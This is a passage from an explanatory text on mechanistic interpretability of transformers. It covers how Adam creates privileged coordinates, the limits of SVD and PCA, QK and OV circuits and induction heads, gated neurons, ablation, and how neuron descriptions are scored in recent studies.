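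- **Normalisation.** They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike. The extreme coordinates were still there.
- **Rounding errors in the finished model.** They rotated this model's matrices. The loss hardly changed, so the model didn't depend on its axes to work.
- **Rounding errors in training.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, with a kurtosis of about 3 in the residual stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers computed in.

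That left Adam, the optimiser that developers have used to train most language models. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam uses this rule instead:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because each weight has its own v, the step depends on the axes. On the first step, m/√v is 1 or −1 for every weight whose gradient isn't zero. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 30 degrees turns the same gradient into (0.866, 0.5), but Adam moves along (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees. After rotating back, this step is 15 degrees away from the original one. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases.

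Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after ruling out other explanations, but didn't claim to have proved its role. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with plain gradient descent plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although the gradient descent model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

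Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *From Attention to Activation*, keeping Adam and changing only its axes. They rotated the gradients before Adam processed them and rotated the resulting steps back. Together with a small change to softmax, this reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, and the model performed as well as before. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that raising Adam's ε, which weakens the separate treatment of each weight, also reduces outliers.

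Adam is probably not the whole cause. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that rescales each gradient matrix as a whole. A model trained entirely without Adam still had an excess kurtosis of 361, compared with 1,819 for the standard model. Excess kurtosis fell to 0.04 only when they also used a single scale for all coordinates in the normalisation and added a trainable matrix next to the embedding. A model of 1.4 billion parameters that they trained this way on a trillion tokens developed no extreme coordinates.

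Which coordinates are special seems to be an accident. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of the language model Pythia-410m with different random seeds. At the token with the most extreme values, the three largest coordinates were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. In the version whose training the paper followed, the order had settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

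The large values may still be useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network can use them to scale down the other coordinates. Dividing the list (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). With a third entry of 12, the first two become 0.23 and 0.31. Training of 2-billion-parameter models broke down when the researchers capped all residual-stream values at 100. When they gave a model a separate way to scale down its activations, the extreme values became much smaller and the loss improved slightly.

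This explains why a large value in some direction might help a network, while Adam explains why that direction falls on an axis. Qiu and colleagues report that normalisation layers often multiply the special coordinates by very small scales, such as 0.006, which would be harder if those coordinates weren't on an axis. But the models that Elhage and colleagues trained with rotations did equally well without any such alignment. Either way, the special coordinates are little help to someone trying to read a model, because there are only a few of them, they mostly seem to control the size of everything else, and the remaining axes are still close to arbitrary.

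### What a single weight depends on

Even where the axes are fixed, a reader can learn very little from a weight of 0.7. It might connect "this text is in French" to "the next word is *le*", or an open bracket to a closing one. Its contribution also depends on the size of the incoming activation, and is about 0.007 if the activation is usually around 0.01 but about 70 if it is usually around 100.

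Weights also have to be interpreted together. Suppose two of a neuron's inputs always have the same value. Then the weights 0.7 and 0.3 have the same effect as 1 and 0, or as 100 and −99, because only their sum matters. To discover that the inputs are always equal, an analyst has to run the network or study the layers that produce them.

Finding the variables first, as Olah recommends, is partly circular, because a variable's meaning depends on the operations that use it. Analysts can start from the network's inputs and outputs, where each number belongs to a known token or pixel, and work inwards.

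Sometimes a whole matrix means little by itself, because the network only uses its product with another matrix. If one step multiplies a number by 2 and the next multiplies it by 6, the network computes 12 times the number, and factors of 3 and 4 would give the same result. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves the corresponding result for two of the matrices in an attention head.

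### A different matrix for every input

Without ReLU, a network's matrices could be multiplied together into one. ReLU makes each neuron either on for a particular input, passing its total along, or off, contributing nothing. If D is a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and 0 everywhere else, the layer computes W₂DW₁h, ignoring biases. W₂DW₁ is a single matrix, but it changes with the input because D does. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, so it can apply up to 2ⁿ different matrices.

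The equality test has three neurons and therefore 2³ = 8 possible patterns, of which four occur:

| Range of d = v − x | Neurons that are on | What the circuit computes |
|---|---|---|
| d ≤ −1 | None | 0 |
| −1 < d ≤ 0 | ReLU(d + 1) | d + 1 |
| 0 < d ≤ 1 | ReLU(d + 1), ReLU(d) | (d + 1) − 2d = 1 − d |
| d > 1 | All three | (d + 1) − 2d + (d − 1) = 0 |

Each row is a simple formula, and none of them is an equality test. The test consists in how the circuit switches between them.

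The other four patterns can't occur, because a neuron with a lower threshold is always on when one with a higher threshold is. In general, n neurons with k inputs can produce at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k) patterns, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For 40 neurons and 10 inputs, the same ratio as in a typical MLP layer, the limit is about 1.2 billion patterns out of 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. That rules out most patterns but still leaves far too many to list, and real layers have thousands of neurons.

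Activation functions smoother than ReLU don't switch sharply between on and off, so the matrix changes gradually with the input. Attention also makes the matrix vary, because how much a head attends to each position depends on the text.

A network is much easier to understand on a single input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, observe that networks don't seem to use all their parameters at once. If a neuron is off for an input, its weights don't affect the output, and neither do weights that read from a direction in which the activations are zero. An analyst can therefore often explain a single output with a small part of the network. It is harder to combine many such explanations into one that holds for all inputs.

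These problems get worse as models grow. The language model Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and looking at them all, one per second, would take about 32,000 years. A computer can sort and search them much faster, but someone has to specify what to look for.

### Does singular value decomposition give natural coordinates?

An engineer might object that mathematicians solved the problem of arbitrary axes long ago. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into simple pieces:

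W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points in the direction v, multiplies that by a strength σ (the singular value), and outputs the result in the direction u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Rotating the residual stream rotates these directions with it and leaves the strengths unchanged, so the matrix itself seems to determine which axes to use.

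SVD addresses the rotation problem and also works on products of matrices, but it often gives the wrong directions. For example, the rotation that stored a and b above has singular values that are both 1, so every pair of perpendicular directions gives an equally valid SVD, and SVD can't identify the pair that separates a from b.

When the strengths differ, SVD gives a definite answer, but its directions are always perpendicular. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that detects the direction (1, 0) and another that detects (0.6, 0.8), which is 53 degrees away. The SVD of the matrix with these two rows has strengths 1.26 and 0.63 and input directions (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894). The stronger piece responds to the direction halfway between the two neurons' directions, so it picks up both. The weaker piece responds to the difference between them.

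SVD's answer can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, a ReLU layer's output stays the same. But the strongest input direction moves from halfway between the two neurons' input directions to almost exactly (1, 0). This happens because SVD is computed from one matrix alone, without the nonlinear function that follows it.

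A related method, principal component analysis (PCA), uses the activations instead of the weights and finds the perpendicular directions in which they vary most. SliceGPT's success shows that these directions are good for deciding what to delete. Guda (2026), in *Content based privilege transformer residual streams*, found that scrambling the activations along the directions of greatest variation changed a model's text after about one token on average, compared with about 23 for random directions. But the direction representing the token the model was about to predict was 84 to 87 degrees away from the main PCA directions. This is slightly closer than chance, since random directions in such large spaces are usually within a degree or so of perpendicular. Ranking directions by variation would still miss the one that decides the next token.

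Large singular values don't reliably indicate importance either. *S2D* (2026) argues that the strongest directions in a language model's matrices do carry meaning, but that their extreme strengths are mostly a by-product of the Adam optimizer. Some structure is also visible only in the original axes. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) marks every weight more than four standard deviations from zero, which reveals patterns that SVD alone does not show.

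The most serious limitation of SVD and PCA is that they can't find more directions than the space has dimensions. Many researchers believe that networks store more properties than that, a hypothesis called superposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a key reason why such methods have fallen out of favour for taking language models apart. Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD, their method for splitting weight matrices, as similar to SVD, except that it allows more pieces and chooses them by their effects on the rest of the network.

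## Rewriting attention so that its steps can be read

An attention head stores its queries, keys and values along largely arbitrary axes, but these cancel out when an analyst multiplies the right matrices together. Elhage and colleagues identified those matrices in a 2021 report. They studied transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers and left out layer normalisation, which let them rewrite a whole model as tables that relate words to words, without changing what it computes.

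### The two products in an attention head

Call a head's query, key, value and output matrices Q, K, V and O, and let hᵢ be the residual stream at position i. To score position j, the head compares the query at i with the key at j:

score(i, j) = (Qhᵢ)ᵀ(Khⱼ) = hᵢᵀ (QᵀK) hⱼ

If Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position j receives after softmax, the head's output is:

output at i = O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V hⱼ) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (OV) hⱼ

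Q and K matter only through the query-key (QK) product, QᵀK, which determines where the head attends. V and O matter only through the output-value product, OV, which determines what the head passes on from there.

Software keeps the four matrices separate because that takes less memory and computation. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the four matrices have 196,608 weights per head, while the two products would have 1,179,648 entries. Many recent models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the QK product varies with the distance between i and j.

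In the first layer, the residual stream contains only the embeddings of the input tokens. The embedding matrix E has one column per token, and the unembedding matrix U has one row per token. Multiplying them in gives two tables:

- **EᵀQᵀKE** gives a score for every pair of tokens, which says how strongly the head attends from one to the other.
- **UOVE** says how much each token, if the head attends to it, raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token.

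Every row and column now belongs to a known token, so a person can say what each entry means.

### Expanding a transformer into paths

A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from the table UE. Because it has no access to earlier tokens, it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

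With one attention layer, the final residual stream is the current token's embedding plus whatever the heads added. Multiplying this sum by U gives

logits at i = UE[tᵢ] + Σ Aᵢⱼ · UOVE[tⱼ]

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, M[t] is the column of table M for token t, and the sum runs over all heads and all positions up to i. Each term is a path from an input token to the output. A model with 12 heads has 13 kinds of path, one that skips the attention layer and one through each head.

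A path through a head amounts to a collection of rules, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, that each relate an earlier word, the current word and the next word. For "keep … in mind", the QK table has a high score for attending from "in" to "keep", and the OV table has a positive entry from "keep" to "mind". Other rules reflect how the model splits words into tokens. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" without one, so some heads attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

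The tables also explain some odd mistakes. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to an earlier "keep" whenever the current word is "in" or "at", and full attention to "keep" would raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 4 each. Then "keep … in" correctly raises "mind" by 2, but it also raises "bay" by the same amount. The head can't avoid this, because its OV table doesn't take the current word into account. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the tables.

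Softmax makes each earlier token's share of attention depend on the scores of the others, so a one-layer model is not a simple lookup table of skip-trigrams. If "keep" has a score of 2 and ten other tokens have a score of 0, "keep" gets about 42% of the attention. If one of the ten has a score of 5 instead, "keep" gets only about 4%. The logits are a simple sum only once the shares are fixed, so analysts often record the shares on a given text and hold them constant.

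The tables are also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries, though a head with 64-entry queries and values needs only 6.4 million numbers to generate one. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression. The method is fully understood, but the contents are far too large for anyone to keep in mind.

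### How an induction head works

In a model with two layers, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it can happen through the query, the key or the value. V-composition moves information in two steps, as a single "virtual" head could. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, so the model can do things that no list of skip-trigrams can.

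The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the text so far is "Mr Dursley met Mrs Durs", and the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The right continuation is "ley". Two heads can find it together:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It reads the token there and writes "the token before this one was …" into the current position's residual stream.
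2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "urs". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches positions that follow an earlier "urs".
3. The induction head reads the token at the matching position, "ley", and raises the logit of "ley".

| Position | Token | Preceding token, as written by the first head | Matches the query "urs"? |
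|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | – | No |
| 2 | D | Mr | No |
| 3 | urs | D | No |
| 4 | ley | urs | Yes |
| 5 | met | ley | No |
| 6 | Mrs | met | No |
| 7 | D | Mrs | No |
| 8 | urs | D | No |

If O′ and V′ are the output and value matrices of the previous-token head, the part of the attention score that does this matching is

E[tᵢ]ᵀ (QᵀK)(O′V′) E[tⱼ₋₁]

The score should be high when tᵢ, the current token, is the same as tⱼ₋₁, the token before position j. In the example, i is 8, j is 4, and both tokens are "urs". If nothing matches, the induction head mostly attends to the start of the text and adds very little.

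A one-layer model can't do this because the key at "ley" contains no information about the word before it. Such a model can copy an earlier word only where that word fits patterns learned in training. An induction head works even if the words never appeared together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places.

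### Testing the two-head account

If this account is right, an induction head's OV table should mostly copy, and its matching table should mostly pair each token with itself. Elhage and colleagues checked both with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a list of numbers v that M only rescales (Mv = λv), and the number λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV table, v is a weighted group of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to the group raises its own logits. A head that copies each of two tokens has eigenvalues 1 and 1, while one that swaps them has 1 and −1. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

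By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. In the two-layer model, the eigenvalues of both tables were overwhelmingly positive for all the induction heads. The researchers chose these heads because they composed strongly with the previous-token head, but strong composition can also be negative, so the positive eigenvalues are still evidence. However, a head can pass the test without copying every token. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first token lowers its own logit.

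They also used ablation to check whether they could ignore V-composition. They fixed the attention shares, removed every path that passed through two heads in a row, and found that the loss changed little. Fixing the shares preserved the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the test didn't measure how much those matter. Later they found that a software bug had distorted their measurements of composition. The corrected figures still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

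*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* reports a stricter test on another two-layer model without MLP layers. Feeding the model's induction heads a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on passages ending in tokens where induction tends to help. The researchers then restored only the information that the heads use according to the two-head account, and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed.

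| Claim tested | Share of the damage undone |
|---|---|
| Values depend only on the token at the attended position | 90% |
| Keys depend only on the preceding token, through the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries depend only on the current token | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

A more complicated account reached 86%. It lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, so a head can respond more strongly when both "D" and "urs" match. It also includes several other first-layer heads, some of which attend to earlier copies of the current token. The simple account therefore identifies a real mechanism but leaves out much of the information that determines where these heads attend.

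### Induction heads in larger models

The link between the two heads also exists in models with MLP layers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated from the weights alone how strongly each part of GPT-2 small can read what each earlier part writes. One previous-token head had the strongest K-composition with all five of the model's induction heads. V-composition was weaker than chance for 65% of head pairs and stronger for 25%, which fits the small role it played in the two-layer model.

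But the five induction heads account for only part of the model's ability to predict repeated text. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Ablating the five heads removed 60.8% of this improvement. Ablating a group of 30 heads that are closely connected in the weights, including those five, removed 94.7%, compared with about 2% for random groups of the same size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found a similar spread in Pythia 410M, where the ability disappeared completely only after 11 heads were ablated. This is weaker evidence, because the model got just 3.7% of the test predictions right before any ablation.

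Some of these heads may be backups for others. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in Pythia 160M, some heads became better at induction when others became worse. Others only seem redundant. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some induction heads look for a long matching passage and others for a short one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a "statistical" version, which reproduces how often each continuation has occurred. If "urs" has been followed by "ley" three times and by "a" once, it gives "ley" a probability of 75% and "a" a probability of 25%.

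Induction heads in larger models also match more than identical words. To describe these heads, researchers write the QK and OV products in terms of features, which are properties of the text that a network represents as directions in activation space. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention scores using pairs of features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads as rules that resemble skip-trigrams, with features in place of words. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds readable parts of the QK product in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

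In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used features to study an induction head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to rhyme. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. Its QK product matches the "ee" sound rather than the exact word, while its OV product copies as in ordinary induction. Other heads match translations, opposites or family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle". So dividing attention into QK and OV products still helps in a much larger model, though tables of words no longer do.

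Later work has given less support to Elhage and colleagues' broader hypothesis that induction heads are a central reason why language models of all sizes can learn from their context. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. They gave 12 models ten examples of a task and ablated one kind of head while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt performance about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads hurt it far more.

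Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers measure learning from context. Earlier work compared a model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and by that measure induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. The damage from ablating induction heads grew as the text got longer, while the damage from ablating function-vector heads levelled off. Induction heads seem to help models use long texts, but large models usually don't depend on them to pick up a task from a few examples. They may still help a model develop that ability, because many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training.

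### Where the method stops

Path expansion works best when each head does one job that no other head shares. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three apparently unrelated jobs. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, connects the pieces of long words, and connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". They tried every year and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. Goodfire's VPD method found parts that span several heads, which may be an example.

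Another problem is the number of paths. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 13² = 169 paths to the logits, even with all attention shares fixed. GPT-2 small, which has twelve such layers, has 13¹², or about 23 trillion. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into programs, and has to remove unimportant paths in stages because the full expansion would be too large.

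Layer normalisation also complicates the sum. It divides by a number that depends on the whole residual stream, so the effect of one path depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues replace this number with a constant. This approximation was good mainly in models that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data, and the researchers' translation failed for models that couldn't.

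MLP layers are the biggest obstacle to expanding a model into paths. The expansion relies on the rule that a matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of the separate results, and ReLU breaks this rule. If one path contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron's activation is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but treating the paths separately would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. Elhage and colleagues point out that MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that many attention heads also depend on them.

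An analyst can still expand the paths on either side of an MLP layer. In a one-layer model, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by E shows which words activate it directly, and multiplying its outgoing weights by U shows which next words it makes more likely. In deeper models, a neuron's input also depends on neurons in earlier layers, so the analyst needs to know what those neurons represent, which Elhage and colleagues had little success in working out.

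## What a single neuron does

The formula for an MLP layer can be split into one term for each neuron. If r stands for a ReLU neuron's incoming weights (its row of W₁), b for its bias and w for its outgoing weights (its column of W₂), the neuron adds this to the residual stream:

ReLU(r · h + b) × w

A neuron's role therefore consists of both which inputs make it fire, or give it a large activation, and what it adds to the residual stream when it does. These can concern different things. For example, a neuron might fire when the text is about Ireland and add a direction that makes "Dublin" more likely.

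Because w is fixed, a neuron can add more or less of one vector but can't switch to another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's residual stream to shift its behaviour in a particular way. In a neuron's case, the text determines how much of its vector the neuron adds.

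### Gated neurons and their two sides

Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have a second list of incoming weights, g. In the version called SwiGLU, the activation is

Swish(g · x) × (r · x)

where x is the residual stream after normalisation and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Swish resembles ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive and close to 0 when z is large and negative, but it dips slightly below zero in between.

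| g · x | r · x | Swish(g · x) | Activation | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 | A lot of w |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 | A lot of −w |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.8 | A little of −w |
| −8 | 3 | −0.003 | −0.008 | Almost nothing |

A ReLU neuron can only add w, because its activation is never negative, but a gated neuron can also subtract it. Suppose g detects that a verb is likely to come next, and r and w both point in the direction for the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron makes "review" more likely if the stream already points toward it, and even less likely if the stream points away. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) call this conditional enrichment in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also found neurons for which the small dip in Swish matters, so treating Swish as a smooth ReLU can give the wrong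 answer.

A gated neuron's positive and negative activations come from different inputs. When g · x is large, the activation is roughly (g · x)(r · x), which is most positive for inputs along g + r and most negative for inputs along g − r. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that these directions are nearly perpendicular and therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

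The sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both r and w leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. A researcher who looks only at positive activations can therefore miss a neuron's main job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when r · x is negative, so it always adds −w, which is the direction for "John". An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. From its inputs alone, the neuron might seem to have two unrelated jobs, but its output is the same in both contexts.

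### Reading the strongest examples

Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case. A neuron stands for "blue" if it is highly active whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing its activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. To find out what a neuron stands for, researchers usually start by running the model on a large collection of text and reading the passages where the neuron is most active.

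Those passages can make a neuron's behavior look simpler than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the units of a transcoder, which researchers train to replace an MLP layer using many more units, with few active at once. They tested how easily one unit's passages can be distinguished from another's. The neurons did about as well as the transcoder's units when the test used only the strongest passages, but noticeably worse when it used passages from the whole range of activations.

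The passages can also look more confusing than they should. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated passages, the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which was hard to see because the software had only looked at the text before the point where the neuron fired.

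One remedy is to sort the passages that activate a neuron by meaning before describing them. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this and writes a description for each group, for example one for causal explanations and one for uses of prepositions. This helps with a neuron that has a few distinct functions, but the method still groups passages by the inputs alone, so it would probably split the John neuron's passages into two groups.

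### Reading the weights

An analyst can learn something about a neuron from its weights, without running any text through the model. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of neurons' incoming and outgoing weights in 12 models, using cosine similarity, which ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. In the early and middle layers, more neurons strengthen what they detect (enrichment), while neurons in later layers tend more towards removing it (depletion). The researchers suggest that enrichment neurons help the model recall facts by adding related information about a word.

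These angles describe how a neuron's input relates to its output, but not what concept either represents. They can also mislead, because in many neurons g and r are nearly perpendicular, which suggests they represent different concepts, yet both seem to represent the same one. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, since the neuron responds strongly only if both tests agree.

In a one-layer model, multiplying w by the unembedding matrix is enough to show what a neuron adds. In a deeper model, this ignores the later layers, which may use w for something else. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is meant to account for those layers. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text, then gives the words that a direction in the residual stream tends to promote.

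Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions have very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. Their improved version groups activations into clusters, gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings, and filters out spurious words. Even a good average describes what a vector usually does, which may differ from what it does in a particular text. A list of words also describes a concept poorly when no word exists for it.

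### Switching neurons off

Ablation tests directly whether a neuron matters, but it can miss neurons that share a function. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none mattered. Removing all six changed the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

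They repeated the test on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if all the probabilities stay the same. If a model is certain of the next word and an ablation lowers that word's probability to 50%, the divergence is 0.69.

| What the researchers removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six "an" neurons | 4.99 |
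| All neurons except four that are nearly always important | 3.15 |
| All neurons except those four and the six "an" neurons | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers were enough to preserve most predictions. Removing six random neurons hardly changed anything. Removing the "an" neurons also made little difference on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", because the phrase is common enough that the model still continues it with "example".

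### Testing a description by prediction

A description such as "fires on the names of rivers" is a hypothesis, and researchers can test it by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the description and estimates the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations. In detection, which is easier, the language model only predicts whether a whole passage activates the neuron.

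A bad description of a unit can still score well. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on the word "stop" in certain contexts. A description that names only the word "stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation with the unit's actual activations. A description that mentions only "stop" after "don't" may be too narrow and miss other cases.

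The score also depends on which passages the testers choose. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a detection test on 100 random neurons from a model that keeps only its most active neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its strongest examples, then used the description to classify 20 new examples, ten where the neuron was active and ten where it was silent. It was right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over an ordinary model with the same loss. That implies about 61% for the ordinary model, where guessing would give 50%. But the active examples were chosen in proportion to activation strength, so the test gives little evidence about weak activations.

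A neuron that predicts a concept almost perfectly may not represent it. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neuron that best distinguished text containing the phrase from other text. These neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, meaning that a random example with the phrase had a higher activation than a random one without it 98.8% of the time. Yet the passages that activated the neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase. A neuron can score well on this test by responding moderately to a phrase, even if it responds most strongly to something else.

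Plausible descriptions can also arise by chance. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI, where several interpretability methods have produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights. A good score for neurons therefore means little until researchers have tried the same procedure on something with no structure to find.

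### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early interpretability researchers studied image models and found many neurons that matched a recognisable concept. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, the most famous of which fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one possible explanation and the subject of the next section. Another possible explanation is that the network stores its features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons, like the rotated a and b in the earlier example.

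Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project at OpenAI that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field then turned to features that researchers learn from a network's activations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image model, the principal components of the activations gave more complete and more readable explanations than the neurons did.

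Interest in neurons returned in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons can describe a model's behaviour as compactly as learned features. In October, Cammarata argued in an essay that the earlier results came mostly from poor tools and flaws in early models. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron sides in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, but warned that the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

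### The Goodfire study of November 2026

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far of the case for neurons. The test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer is divided into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Their first experiment set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. So although neurons have been found to look confusing across their whole range, most of the confusion may lie in activations that the model hardly depends on. Still, the 2.9% is an average over text, and a model could lose a rare ability without changing the average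 much.

To see what each neuron does in context, they then took many of its firings and traced which earlier neurons had caused them and which later ones used the result. They grouped similar firings into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons, however, were polysemantic.

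Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulation.** The researchers ablated the neuron and put back activations predicted from its description. In the high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair at best.
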